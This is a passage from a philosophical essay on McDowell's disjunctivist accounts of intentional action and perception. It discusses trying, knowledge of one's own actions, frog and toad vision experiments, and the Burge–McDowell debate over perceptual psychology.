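But an action in progress includes some success. McDowell says that at every point after the start, a stretch of the action is complete, so the woman who never reaches the far side has still walked to the middle. It must also be true that she is crossing. Anscombe imagines writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. If the chalk leaves no mark, she only thinks she is writing. This failure is much more like an illusion than the accident with the bus is, since someone who seems to see a cat where there is none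 isn't seeing one either. In both perception and action, then, McDowell's basic case cannot occur unless conditions in the world allow it.

Perception and intentional action differ in how much cooperation they need from the world. Someone who sees that the cat is asleep has already seen that it is, and nothing that happens later can leave her seeing incomplete. In this respect seeing is like walking, which McDowell calls an activity. As soon as someone is walking, she has walked, but she can be crossing a street for some time before she has crossed it.

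It is also sometimes unclear whether an action is in progress. *McDowell on action and intention #2* (2017) quotes Adrian Haddock's variation on Anscombe's example, in which the chalk crumbles after a few letters and the writer picks up another piece and carries on. Haddock says, plausibly, that she is still writing the sentence while she reaches for the chalk. If that is right, it is hard to say how long an interruption would have to be before she was no longer writing. A person may also be unsure whether she sees something or only seems to, but usually because she can't tell which, not because "seeing" still applies during interruptions as "writing" does.

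McDowell also argues that seeing requires a particular object in a way that intention in action does not. Nobody can have a cat in view unless there is a particular cat that she sees. Robert Brandom and George Wilson suggested that an intention in action is likewise directed at a particular action, but McDowell replies that while the woman is crossing the street, there is not yet any such thing as her crossing of it, and there may never be one. "I am baking a cake" does not mean "There is a cake that I am baking", because a cook who is interrupted before there is a cake was still baking one. McDowell thinks the cook's meaning does not depend on whether someone who could survey the whole of time would see the cake she is going to produce, since she can understand her own statement without waiting to find out how the baking goes.

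Mistakes in action also differ from mistakes in belief. Anscombe describes a man shopping from a list, followed by a detective who writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he does, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. Philosophers often express this difference by saying that intentions and beliefs have opposite directions of fit with the world. Frost (2012) argues that the idea of direction of fit is hopeless because it treats intention and belief as mirror images, whereas thought about what to do differs from thought about what is so in ways that no such symmetry can capture. If Frost is right, that would limit how much McDowell can learn about action from perception, but it wouldn't refute his account of intention in action, which he supports with examples of action.

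### Trying

The causal theorist has an obvious reply, which is that crossing a street and failing to cross it have something in common, namely trying. O'Shaughnessy and the English philosopher Jennifer Hornsby both argued that everyone who acts intentionally tries to do something. One could use their idea against McDowell as follows:

1. A woman recovering from a stroke sets out to cross the street. Her doctor doubts that she can do it but says, truly, that she is trying to.
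2. She gets across. The doctor was wrong to doubt her, but it is still true that she was trying.
3. The doctor's doubts made no difference to what she was doing.
4. So people also try to cross the street when nobody doubts that they can.
5. Someone whose legs fail her completely may try to cross without crossing.
6. So crossing a street consists of trying to cross it and the leg movements that the trying causes.

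Davidson would replace the trying with beliefs and desires, and Searle would replace it with what he calls "intentions in action". On either view, the inner part could be the same whether or not the legs move.

The first five steps are convincing, but the last does not follow from them. Perhaps when the woman succeeds, her trying is the crossing itself, and when her legs fail, there is only an attempt. O'Shaughnessy believed that people always try when they act, but still held that willing is an aspect of the acting, not its cause. McDowell does not discuss trying in the lecture, but he could say the same. Jensen considers a "disjunctivism of trying". On this kind of view, we understand a mere attempt as an action that failed.

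This answer shows that the causal theory is optional, but not that it is false. As with seeing and seeming to see, we may need to mention crossing to say what someone is trying to do, but the trying may still be an ingredient of both success and failure. The same brain event may occur in the person whose legs fail and in someone who walks normally. McDowell would say that this event enables people to walk but isn't itself part of their walking.

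In *Action and Trying*, McGinn makes one point that supports McDowell and another that opposes him. A footballer who tries to score has her mind on the goal and the goalkeeper, and may not think about her leg at all, which is evidence against the view that people basically try to move their bodies. But McGinn infers that trying does not depend on having a body, so that even a disembodied mind could try to do things if it had suitable causal connections with the world. McDowell holds that the idea of intending to cross a street presupposes the ability to move one's limbs. He is probably right about streets, since it is hard to see what trying to walk across one would be for a creature that had never been able to move. It is less clear that every kind of trying requires a body.

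Davidson described another difficulty for the causal theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope, and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He realises that he could be rid of them by loosening his grip, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement they would justify, but he does not let go intentionally. So for an action to be intentional, they must cause the movement in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying what the right way was. McDowell doesn't face the problem in this form, because he doesn't analyse action as a movement plus a cause. But he doesn't explain what distinguishes the climber from someone who lets go on purpose, beyond saying that the second man is acting and the first is not. Causal theorists have at least tried to say more, for instance by requiring the movement to be sensitive to the content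 of the state that causes it.

A related complaint is that in a sequence of mental causes and bodily effects, nobody seems to be doing anything. In *Agency and Alienation*, Hornsby rejects the idea of looking for an agent among the workings of the mind. She thinks we should look instead at the agent's place in the world they inhabit, which is close to McDowell's view. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, a dissertation that defends the causal theory, takes the complaint seriously. It adds an account of self-moving agents, in terms of norms, to explain how movements caused by mental states can be something the whole agent does. If this works, whole agents matter on the causal theory too, though mental states would still be among the causes of what they do.

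### Knowing what one is doing

McDowell also argues from the knowledge people have of their own actions. If someone asks the woman in the road what she is doing, she can say "I am crossing the street" without watching her legs to find out. In *What is the content of an intention in action?* (2010), McDowell claims that these words also give the content of her intention. Davidson thought instead that an intention is something like an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable.

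Davidson's reason was that a single good feature isn't enough to justify acting. Pig's tripe may be full of some vitamin and still taste disgusting, so he thought the person who eats it must also judge that the vitamin outweighs the taste. McDowell disagrees, as *McDowell on action and intention #2* explains. Someone can eat tripe simply because it contains the vitamin, and telling us so explains what he did, even if we think he was foolish to ignore the taste. Davidson had used his account to describe weakness of will, in which people act against their better judgement. McDowell can describe it too, as acting for a reason that one judges to be outweighed. So far neither view has a clear advantage.

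McDowell's view better explains how the woman knows what she is doing. If her intention is a thought she would express by saying "I am crossing the street", and this intention is her crossing, then by having it she can know what is happening in the road. She could not know this just by judging that crossing would be desirable.

The chalk that leaves no mark is a problem for this argument. Anscombe wrote that her knowledge would have been the same even if the words had not appeared, but she can't have known that she was writing if she was not. One could conclude that in both cases she knew only that she was trying to write, and that people have this direct knowledge only of their own attempts. McDowell instead proposes a form of disjunctivism, in which she knows that she is writing when the words appear and only seems to know it when they don't. As with seeing, an ability that sometimes fails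 can still give her knowledge, in this case of what is happening on the board.

Davidson also had a counterexample to the idea that people must know what they are doing intentionally. A man presses hard on a pile of paper to make ten carbon copies, without knowing whether the marks are reaching the bottom sheet. If they are, he is making ten copies intentionally. Michael Thompson, an American philosopher whom McDowell draws on in the lecture, replies that a normal person would check the copies and start again if necessary. If the man has only one attempt, he is more like someone who buys a lottery ticket and hopes to win. The reply is fairly persuasive about the copies, but it raises a doubt about Anscombe's example, because someone who writes with her eyes shut and has no chance to look may not know whether she is writing either.

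Markos Valaris's chapter *Control and Knowledge in Action*, in *Reason in Nature* (edited by Boyle and Mylonaki, 2022), develops themes from McDowell. In *Knowledge in Action* (2026), Valaris rejects analyses that divide an intentional action into a mental part and a bodily part, and argues that to control what one is doing is to exercise a capacity for practical knowledge. Shepherd and Carter, in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, argue that people can act intentionally without knowing what they are doing. They offer a case in which the agent's control is central, unlike in Davidson's example of the copier. If their case works, it counts against McDowell's claim that an agent can state an intention in action as knowledge. McDowell could still hold that trying has to be understood in terms of acting, since a man can be making ten copies whether or not he knows that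 he is.

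## The frog experiments and what it is to inhabit an environment

McDowell's examples of intentional action involve people, who can usually say what they are doing. A frog can't, but it catches flies by sight. In *The Content of Perceptual Experience*, which Noë and Thompson reprint, McDowell uses the frog to work out what it takes for an animal to be informed of something. He starts from a famous physiological study.

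### Recording from the optic nerve

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve, which carries signals from the eye to the brain. They chose frogs partly because a frog's eyes do not follow moving things as ours do, and partly because the connection between eye and brain is fairly simple. On land, a frog leaps at anything that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one, including a dangling bit of meat, but it will starve surrounded by food that does not move.

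Earlier physiologists had tested such fibres with small spots of light, and classified them by whether they fired when the light came on, when it went off, or both. Lettvin and colleagues suspected this was the wrong test. They imagined a man who watches the clouds and sends coded reports to a weather station. His code has words for things he sees in the sky, so anyone who tried to decipher it by flashing lights at him would fail. So the researchers planned to show the frogs things a frog would eat or flee from, as well as various shapes, still and moving.

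Lettvin and colleagues opened a small flap of bone behind the frog's eye or over its brain and inserted a fine metal electrode. The frog lay stretched out on cork under a moist cloth, a position in which frogs keep still. A grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, stood in front of its eye. Small magnets held the test objects against the inside, and the experimenters moved them with a larger magnet on the outside. For each fibre, they looked for the kind of stimulus that made it fire most, and then for the feature of that stimulus that mattered, such that changing the other features made little difference.

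Almost all the fibres belonged to four groups. One group fired when a sharp edge entered a small part of the field of view, and kept firing if the edge stopped there. A second group, the "net convexity detectors", fired at small dark objects with a curved outline. A third fired only at moving edges, and a fourth fired when a large area became darker. All four groups worked much the same in bright and very dim light. The fibres end in a part of the frog's brain called the tectum, where each group has its own layer and each layer forms a map of the retina.

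The convexity detectors interested the experimenters most. These fibres responded to objects up to about 3 degrees across, roughly six times the apparent width of the moon, but did not respond to straight edges. When a dark square 8 degrees wide entered the area covered by a fibre, which was about 7 degrees wide, the fibre responded well if a corner entered first but not at all if a side did. Jerky movement produced a stronger response than smooth movement. The fibre kept firing if the object stopped inside its area, but a tenth of a second of darkness ended the response permanently.

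In one demonstration, Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, and the fibre did not respond. They then used a magnet to hold a fly-sized object on the photograph. The fibre fired vigorously when only the object moved, but not when the object and the photograph moved together. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", and asked whether there could be a better description of a system for detecting a bug within reach.

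The name suggests more than the experiments established. The fibres responded well to discs that a frog could not eat. Because the frogs lay still throughout, the recordings show what makes the fibres fire but not what a frog does as a result.

### Worms and antiworms

Jörg-Peter Ewert, a German neurobiologist, studied both nerve cells and behaviour in toads. In *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978) compared how often common toads turned towards a moving stripe with how fast cells in the eyes and brains of paralysed toads fired in response to one. The black stripes were 2.5 millimetres wide and up to 25 millimetres long. They moved across a white background either lengthways, like a crawling worm, or at right angles to their length. Ewert called a stripe moving the second way an antiworm.

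In the behavioural tests, the stripe circled the toad 7 centimetres away. A toad hunting the stripe keeps turning to follow it, so the researchers counted turns per minute. The 20 toads turned more often for worms than for antiworms of the same size, and the longer the antiworm was, the less they turned. The preference held at different speeds and distances, in whichever direction the stripe crossed the field of view, and whether the stripe was darker or lighter than the background.

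Ewert and colleagues then plotted the firing rate of six classes of cell against the length of the stripe, and calculated how closely each curve resembled the curve for turning, with 1 as a perfect match. For worms every class scored 0.9, so only the scores for antiworms differed between classes.

| Class of cell | Location | Cells recorded | Match with turning, for antiworms |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | retina | 10 | 0.8 |
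| R3 | retina | 10 | 0.5 |
| R4 | retina | 10 | 0.3 |
| TH3 | region in front of the tectum | 21 | 0.2 |
| T5(1) | tectum | 20 | 0.5 |
| T5(2) | tectum | 18 | 0.9 |

The gap between 0.8 and 0.9 is small for curves based on five lengths of stripe. But T5(2) cells were also the only ones whose preference for worms over antiworms corresponded to that of the toads. Even these cells also responded to squares, though less than to worms, so they were not worm detectors in a strict sense. Ewert and colleagues found no cell that responded to only one shape.

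A match between two curves does not show that the cells make the toad turn, but later work has strengthened the case that they do. Schürg-Pfeiffer, in *Behavior-Correlated Properties of Tectal Neurons in Freely Moving Toads*, recorded from the same class of cell while toads were catching prey, and found that prey objects activated it best. The region in front of the tectum normally inhibits these cells. When that region is damaged, the cells respond strongly to antiworms, and the toads turn towards antiworms too.

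Lettvin and colleagues found that a great deal of sorting happens in the frog's eye itself. Ewert's results suggest that in toads the sorting begins in the eye but becomes selective only in the brain. They also show that a toad's hunting depends on how a thing's shape relates to its movement, not just on whether something small is moving.

### Two controls on what a frog learns

McDowell discusses only the 1959 study, which he uses to illustrate a method. He says that frog life, like all animal life, is a matter of "more or less competently inhabiting an environment". Anyone who claims that frogs learn something by sight therefore has to answer two questions, which McDowell calls controls. The first is what a creature would need to be informed of to live in a frog's environment with exactly the competence that frogs have. The second is whether equipment like a frog's could enable a creature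 to be informed of that.

McDowell thinks the physiology counts against saying that frogs learn where bugs are, which is how a casual observer would probably answer the first question. On his reading, the frog's visual system "simply reacts to any small moving speck". It hardly processes information at all, and does not turn patterns of light into information about bugs. He therefore answers that a frog learns at best that there is a bug-like object, or a small moving speck, at a certain place. Where frogs usually live, such a speck is a bug often enough that this suffices for what he calls their "somewhat low-grade competence". He thinks we must credit frogs with at least this much, because otherwise they would not be in touch with their environment at all.

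McDowell understates what the frog's eye does. The convexity detectors ignore a pattern of dots that moves as a whole, but respond to a single dot that moves separately from the rest. So a better answer might be that the frog learns of a small dark thing moving against its background. For a toad, the answer would also have to include the thing's shape and direction of movement. These corrections don't undermine the method, and they show that physiology can add detail to the answer as well as remove it.

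It is less clear that we need physiology to rule out bugs as what frogs see. The first question is what exactly frogs are competent to do, including where they fail. A creature that could see where the bugs were would not snap at pellets or starve among dead flies. Frogs do both, and anyone could discover this by offering them pellets and dead flies, without recording from a nerve.

Someone who holds that frogs see bugs could reply that frogs sometimes make mistakes, just as people sometimes mistake a wax lemon for a real one. The fibres respond in the same way to a bug and to a pellet that looks and moves like one, which seems to count against this reply. But our eyes also respond in the same way to a lemon and to a perfect wax copy, and McDowell does not conclude that we only ever see something lemon-like. To treat the two cases differently, he would have to point out that people can cut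 the object open and change their minds if it turns out to be wax. He does not say this in the paper, but it fits his view that content depends on the life of the whole creature.

Toads have at least a primitive version of this ability. They gradually stop responding to a worm-like pattern that they see again and again, and Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, suggest that this may keep them from repeatedly approaching leaves moving in the wind. Once a toad has got used to one pattern, certain other patterns can revive its response, although all of them attracted toads about equally at the start. So toads can tell apart some things that they initially hunt in the same way, and someone who counted only their first turns would underestimate what they can see.

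### What the eye tells the brain, and what the environment tells the frog

Michael Arbib, who builds computer models of the brain, suggested that one might prefer to speak of what the frog's eye tells the *frog*, and Dennett approved. McDowell thinks the original title, "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain", was fine as a metaphor for traffic between parts of an animal. The eye sends signals to the part that controls the frog's movements, and a scientist may describe this as one part informing another. It takes further argument to show that the signals also inform the frog.

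When a frog sees, it has access to the pond and the things that move around in it. McDowell finds it ludicrous to suppose that the frog is informed because it has access to the messages its parts exchange, since it would then find out about flies through something like introspection.

McDowell therefore introduces another metaphor, in which the environment tells the frog things by making its features apparent to an animal with the right senses. This is compatible with the metaphor of the eye telling the brain something, which explains how the frog's parts work together. The new metaphor describes what the eyes do for the frog.

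It is a metaphor to say that a frog's eye tells its brain something, or that the pond tells the frog something. McDowell holds that only the second metaphor has a literal truth behind it, which is that the frog becomes informed that something is moving in front of it. He thinks the signals that pass between the frog's parts mean nothing to those parts. He treats the frog differently because it has a life in its environment. He says that an animal's competent inhabiting of its environment is the background against which it makes sense to speak of its being informed. Unlike its eye, a frog has to find food and avoid being eaten, so it matters to the frog where things are moving.

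Miguens (2010), in *A crítica de Mcdowell à concepção dennettiana da percepção*, argues that Dennett should have agreed with McDowell about this. In his own theory of intentional systems, Dennett decides what agents think by looking at the behaviour of the whole agent. Miguens believes that Dennett's interest in the causal workings of the mind drew his attention back inside the agent, and so led him to the presentiment view.

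### What counts as competence

McDowell does not define competent inhabiting, but his example suggests that an animal is competent if it usually gets what it needs in the kind of place where such animals live. This competence comes in degrees and depends on the surroundings. A frog moved from its pond to a tank of dead flies will starve because its food no longer moves, even though it sees as well as before.

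Teleological theories of content also appeal to needs and normal surroundings. They try to explain what a mental state is about in terms of what evolution, or learning in some versions, selected the state or the systems that use it to do. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why causes alone are not enough. If a state were about whatever caused it, a frog's "fly" state would also be about any pellet that caused it, and the frog could never be wrong. The philosopher Ruth Millikan proposes that the frog's state is about frog food. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, and this explains why frogs still have the system that makes them snap. On her theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet misrepresents it as food.

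On McDowell's account, the same frog is right about what it sees, because there is a small moving speck in front of it. It goes wrong only in what it does, which usually gets it a meal but this time does not. Its mistake is more like that of Anscombe's shopper than that of the detective who follows him.

A frog could also be wrong about the speck. If an experimenter stimulated its optic nerve and it snapped at nothing, it would not have been informed of anything, because nobody can be informed of something that is not so. But it would have been as if the frog had been informed. This applies disjunctivism to frogs, though McDowell doesn't discuss such a case in the 1994 paper.

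The encyclopedia describes an example of Pietroski's that shows the difference from Millikan. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the rising sun or flowers. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for this reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf around. Pietroski thinks it means that there is something red, and points out that these kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

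McDowell's method supports Pietroski. The kimu's equipment responds to red and could not make the absence of snorf available to them, even if how they stay alive, considered alone, might suggest that they need to be informed of where the snorf are not. Their behaviour around the flag also supports him. McDowell does not say which control should take priority when they conflict, but he gives priority to the equipment in his treatment of the frog. Karen Neander and Peter Schulte reach a similar conclusion from the science of perception. According to the encyclopedia, they object to theories like Millikan's because standard accounts of vision hold that we represent a thing's invisible properties, such as being nutritious, only after its visible ones.

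The idea of competently inhabiting an environment is less helpful when one wants a precise answer about what a frog perceives. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes an "indeterminacy problem", which a theory has if it allows several contents where science and common sense allow only one. Its example is a type of nerve cell whose activity might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. McDowell moves freely between "bug-like object" and "moving speck", and the idea of competence gives no reason to prefer either. He could reasonably say that neither science nor common sense requires a single answer for frogs, since a frog's life may not be complicated enough to settle the matter.

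A more serious difficulty is to say which creatures are informed of anything at all. The encyclopedia describes ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which guide them down towards sediment low in oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. In their normal surroundings, though, these bacteria have equipment that meets their needs. We could ask both of McDowell's questions about them and answer that they are informed of the direction of the magnetic field. McDowell speaks only of animals, and bacteria are not animals, but that is a fact about biological classification. To deny that bacteria are informed of anything, he would have to explain what competence involves beyond usually getting what one needs.

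### Whether competence presupposes content

In *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, Rupert argues that there is no separate level of reality to which persons and their mental states belong. He thinks the best explanations of intelligent behaviour mix conscious thoughts with unconscious processes, without sorting them into levels. In a note on McDowell's frog, he argues that the fact that ecologists study how successfully animals forage does not by itself establish a separate animal level that philosophers could investigate through reflection or common sense. He also denies that psychologists commit themselves to such a level by keeping track of which subject produced which result.

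Part of this objection does not apply to McDowell, because he does not rely on reflection alone to learn about frogs. He changes his description of what they see because of what Lettvin and colleagues found in the optic nerve. But Rupert is right that research on competence does not by itself show that frogs are literally informed of things. Ewert and colleagues could report how often a toad turned towards a stripe without taking a view on whether the toad was informed that the stripe was there.

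The same example suggests that McDowell's idea may be circular. One can describe a toad's competence neutrally, by counting its turns or the worms it eats. This description does not presuppose content, but neither does it imply that the toad is informed of anything, since a Venus flytrap catches flies too. If one instead says that the toad finds its prey by sight and recognises its enemies, it follows that the toad is informed of things, but only because the description already includes that claim. McDowell's first control presupposes content in the same way, because applying it means asking what a creature would need to be informed of, which assumes that it would need to be informed of something.

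The circularity would undermine a reductive account, but McDowell isn't offering one. He can say that we understand an animal's competence and its being informed of things together, just as we understand what a goal is and what football is together, without defining either first. This position is reasonable, and evidence can still correct particular claims made within it, as it did when McDowell replaced bugs with specks. But it gives him no independent argument against someone who thinks that a frog is only a mechanism and that "informed" is as metaphorical when applied to the whole animal as when applied to the eye. McDowell says denying frogs any contact with their environment looks like a "philosophers' prejudice". The frog and toad experiments don't settle this disagreement, because someone who thinks a frog is only a mechanism could accept every measurement and describe the results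 as movements and electrical impulses.

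## Vision science and the objection that representation begins inside the nervous system

Many philosophers and scientists agree with McDowell that a frog is informed of things but disagree about why. They think the frog is informed because some states of its nervous system represent small moving things. If they are right, representation begins inside the nervous system, and perceiving and acting depend on it. McDowell argues against this view in the later sections of *The Content of Perceptual Experience*, which Noë and Thompson reprint.

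### Syntactic and semantic engines

When someone enters 7 plus 5 on a calculator, the voltages in its circuits change and the display shows 12. We interpret this as a sum, but the calculator doesn't understand numbers. Dennett calls such a device a syntactic engine, because it responds to the structure of its inputs, and contrasts it with a semantic engine, which would respond to their meaning.

McDowell agrees with Dennett that the brain is only a syntactic engine. The sense organs turn light and pressure into nerve impulses, and the brain reacts to patterns in these impulses. It knows nothing about cats, or even about the light that falls on the retina. But McDowell holds that animals are semantic engines, because they become informed of things as they live in their environment.

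Scientists nevertheless describe the visual system as if it interpreted evidence, and McDowell thinks they have no alternative. An animal's competence would be a mystery if it had only a uniform jelly inside it. Nobody knows how to explain what the internal machinery contributes except by describing it as if it took its inputs as signs of what is outside and chose suitable behaviour. McDowell calls this "as if" talk, but he thinks evidence limits how it can be applied. The recordings from the frog's optic nerve convinced him that a frog's visual system does very little interpreting, even in this sense.

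As-if content helps to answer the enabling question of how creatures made of the same stuff as sticks and stones can perceive and think. McDowell denies that it answers the constitutive question of what perceiving is. He argues that an animal's parts are only as-if informed, so if the animal's being informed consisted in its parts' being informed, our hold on the idea that the animal is really informed would become fragile.

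This argument works against someone who explains real content by as-if content, but less well against someone who appeals directly to the physical facts that make the as-if talk useful. No single water molecule is liquid, but a chemist who explains liquidity by how the molecules move does not imply that water is only as-if liquid. In the same way, one could explain what content is in terms of things that have none, without implying that content is unreal. To rule this out, McDowell needs his other claim, that an animal's being informed makes sense only against the background of its life in an environment.

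### Marr and Gibson

David Marr, a British scientist who worked at MIT, developed the best-known computational theory of vision. He thought of vision as using images to work out what is where in the world. In his theory, the visual system starts with the intensity of the light at each point on the retina and uses sharp changes in intensity to produce a sketch of edges. It then works out how far away each visible surface is and how it slopes, partly by comparing the images in the two eyes. Finally, it produces a description of solid shapes. The images alone do not determine what is in the scene, so the system relies on assumptions that are usually true, for example that most surfaces are smooth.

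The American psychologist James Gibson thought of perceiving as something the whole animal does by moving its eyes, head and body, not as something that takes place in the brain. When a woman walks towards a door, everything in view streams outwards from the point she is heading for, so the changing light contains information about where she is going. Gibson held that animals are sensitive to regular connections like this between light and surroundings, and can therefore pick up information directly, without constructing a model from poor images.

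Marr thought Gibson had badly underestimated how hard it is to extract such information from light, and Dennett joked that Gibson treated the visual system as "wonder tissue". McDowell replies that both critics mistook a description of the animal for a description of its machinery. He thinks Gibson was right that an animal simply takes in information when it perceives, rather than processing it, and that Marr could still be right about how its visual system makes this possible. Similarly, a telephone network may turn a friend's voice into pulses and back again, but the person who answers just hears her friend.

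This reconciliation suits McDowell better than it suits Gibson. McDowell admits that Gibson sometimes seems to deny that sensory systems process information at all. If Gibson meant this, he and Marr really did disagree, and Marr was right. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two leading defenders of computational psychology, also argued against Gibson that our only real contact with the world in perception is the stimulation of our sensory receptors, so perceiving must be inference from this stimulation. McDowell would say that this is true of a visual system but not of the person or frog that has it.

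### Brains in vats and consciousness

John Searle remarked that we are all brains in vats, since each brain sits in a vat of bone. McDowell accepts that our brains are in vats and concludes that we are not our brains. It makes no difference to a brain whether its vat is made of bone or glass, or what lies outside it. So if a scientist built a brain in a glass vat and made it go through everything a living person's brain goes through, McDowell thinks this alone would be no reason to suppose there was a mind in the vat. He makes a possible exception for a brain that used to be in a body, because memory might give it some sort of mental life.

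One objection is that it would at least *seem* to a brain in a vat that it was thinking and seeing things, and that this is enough for it to have a mind. McDowell answers that one might as well suppose that things seem a certain way to a calculator. This isn't a very good answer, because the objector thinks experience depends on what happens in a human brain, and nothing like that happens in a calculator. McDowell's exception for brains that were once in bodies also has a strange consequence. If one brain was taken from a body yesterday and another was assembled in the vat as an exact copy, he may have to say that only the first has experiences.

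McDowell treats Dennett's account of consciousness as he treats Dennett's account of perception. Dennett proposed that each of us is conscious in virtue of being organised as he described, with a short-term memory that feeds the system controlling speech. McDowell says this may well be true if it means that the organisation causes or enables us to be conscious, but that it would then still not explain what consciousness is.

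Dennett and McDowell also disagree about where to find the details that people experience but do not report, such as those at the edge of the visual field. Dennett locates them in short-term memory, and McDowell in the part of the world that is open to view. Miguens describes a later example of Dennett's that poses a problem for McDowell's answer. Someone walks into a room papered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. She sees at once that they are all Marilyns, but her eyes can make out only a few of them clearly, and Dennett concludes that she judges that the rest are the same. The portraits are on the wall, as McDowell would insist, but she might not notice if a few in the corner were of someone else. The ones in the corner are therefore open to view only in the sense that she could turn and look at them.

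### Burge's argument from perceptual psychology

Tyler Burge, a philosopher at UCLA, argues that McDowell's disjunctivism conflicts with vision science. He began their exchange with *Disjunctivism and Perceptual Psychology* (2005), which Goldhaber (2019), in *Does perceptual psychology rule out disjunctivism in the theory of perception?*, examines in detail. Burge's main argument is roughly as follows:

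1. The same stimulation of the sense organs can lead to seeing on one occasion and to an illusion on another.
2. In the same perceiver, the same stimulation always produces the same kind of perceptual state, unless something malfunctions or interferes.
3. So seeing and having an illusion can be the same kind of perceptual state.
4. Disjunctivists deny this, so disjunctivism is false.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Beyond about ten metres, our two eyes receive almost the same image. A person standing still with no landmarks to go by cannot distinguish a chair fifteen metres away from a larger one at twenty metres.

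Burge calls the second premise the proximality principle and supports it with research on perceptual constancies, the abilities to perceive a feature as the same although the stimulation changes. For example, the pages of a book look white and the print looks black both indoors and in sunshine, although the black print may reflect ten times as much light outdoors as the white paper did indoors. The visual system must therefore apply some rule to the light it receives, such as comparing the intensities on either side of an edge. Psychologists try to discover these rules. A rule can only operate on what reaches the eye, so it gives the same result for the same light, whether or not that result is correct.

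Goldhaber doubts that psychologists are committed to Burge's principle, because in some illusions two patches that send the same light to the eye look different. But these illusions do not contradict the principle, which concerns the stimulation of the whole body. The patches look different because their surroundings differ, and the surroundings also send light to the eye.

McDowell replied to Burge in *Tyler Burge on disjunctivism* (2010) and in a series of talks. Lindquist (2010), in *McDowell Week Retrospective*, reports a seminar in which McDowell said he was "not in the business of denying" that seeing and illusion have a state in common. In both cases it appears to the perceiver that things are a certain way, but he denies that the two leave her equally well placed to know how things are. Burge's argument may be a stronger objection to other disjunctivists. Subotić (2023), in *Misfiring*,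 discusses it as a challenge to John Campbell, who thinks of seeing as a relation to the thing seen.

In the seminar, McDowell praised Burge's account of the science and drew his own conclusion from it. Psychologists create an illusion by putting someone's visual system into the state it would be in if she were really seeing the thing. So no state of a visual system guarantees that things are as it represents them. But if a person sees that a chair is large, it is large. McDowell infers that seeing is not a state of the visual system, and that perceivers perceive but perceptual systems do not. He compared the visual system to his heart, which circulates his blood although he does not.

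Burge holds that the representations a visual system produces also belong to the individual. The comparison with the heart does little to refute this, because a whole often does what its parts do. If a woman's stomach digests her lunch, she digests it. Burge can also point out that psychologists identify perceptual states partly by asking people what they see, so these states are not just internal processes that people are unaware of. McDowell could accept this and say that people report how things appear to them, which is what seeing and illusion have in common. Burge and McDowell would then disagree about whether seeing is anything more than this common state plus a suitable object in the right place.

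In *Disjunctivism Again* (2011), Burge replied that McDowell had overlooked part of Burge's definition of disjunctivism. According to the full definition, disjunctivists deny that seeing and a matching illusion share any *fundamental* kind that helps to explain them. Burge also thought McDowell could call the science irrelevant only because McDowell was unfamiliar with it.

Goldhaber defends McDowell by arguing that what counts as fundamental depends on what one wants to explain. Psychologists explain why things look as they do, and do not classify perceptual states by whether they provide knowledge. Burge himself acknowledges that they do not use the notion of warrant, or what entitles someone to a belief. If so, McDowell's view is consistent with the science, but he needs more than consistency. An insurer may correctly count only one of two broken legs as an accident at work, even though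 the breaks are no different and a surgeon treats them as the same injury. Burge could say that classifying experiences by whether they provide knowledge is similar, and nothing in psychology shows that he would be wrong.

### Fallibility, and McDowell's last reply

Burge also argued in 2005 that disjunctivists misunderstand what it is for perception to be fallible. In his view, fallibility means that any perceptual state, including one involved in seeing, is of a type that could have been mistaken. McDowell answered that every basketball player sometimes misses free throws, but those who can make them have a capacity to get the ball into the basket, and when they exercise it successfully, the ball goes in. Burge replied that even a successful throw could have missed, for example if a gust of wind had caught the ball.

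In his 2013 reply, McDowell says this is irrelevant. Players have a capacity to make free throws, not just to launch balls towards the basket, and a throw that misses is not a successful exercise of it. In the same way, perception can be a capacity to know how things are even though people sometimes fail when they exercise it. Goldhaber thinks both ways of describing fallibility are coherent, and the fact that people make mistakes does not favour either.

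Burge's real objection may be to McDowell's view that someone who sees that something is so has a conclusive reason to believe it. Burge thinks this cannot be right, because she ought to take it seriously if an expert tells her she is mistaken. Goldhaber replies that someone who falsely believes she has taken LSD may be unable to rely rationally on what she sees, but still has the reason and can use it once she gives up the false belief. This is consistent, though it means she can have a conclusive reason to believe something that it would be irrational for her to believe. Psychologists have no experiment that would decide whether this is possible.

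*Tyler Burge on disjunctivism (II)* (2013) also clarifies McDowell's earlier claims. Burge had objected that the perceptual system is not merely a syntactic engine. McDowell points out that he and Dennett were discussing only the part of the system whose states scientists explain computationally, whereas Burge also includes states of the individual.

McDowell also grants that it was perhaps too provocative to call talk of such systems metaphorical, and now prefers to say that words like "compute" have an extended sense. Computing in the primary sense is something people learn to do, and it requires understanding. When a scientist says that the visual system computes something, she keeps part of this meaning but leaves out the understanding. McDowell takes this idea from Sellars's account of models in science.

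This seems a larger concession than McDowell acknowledges. In the extended sense, calculators really compute. If visual systems represent things in an equally good extended sense, their content is not merely as-if. McDowell can still maintain that these systems understand nothing, and that their states enable an animal to see but do not constitute its seeing.

### Where Burge thinks representation begins

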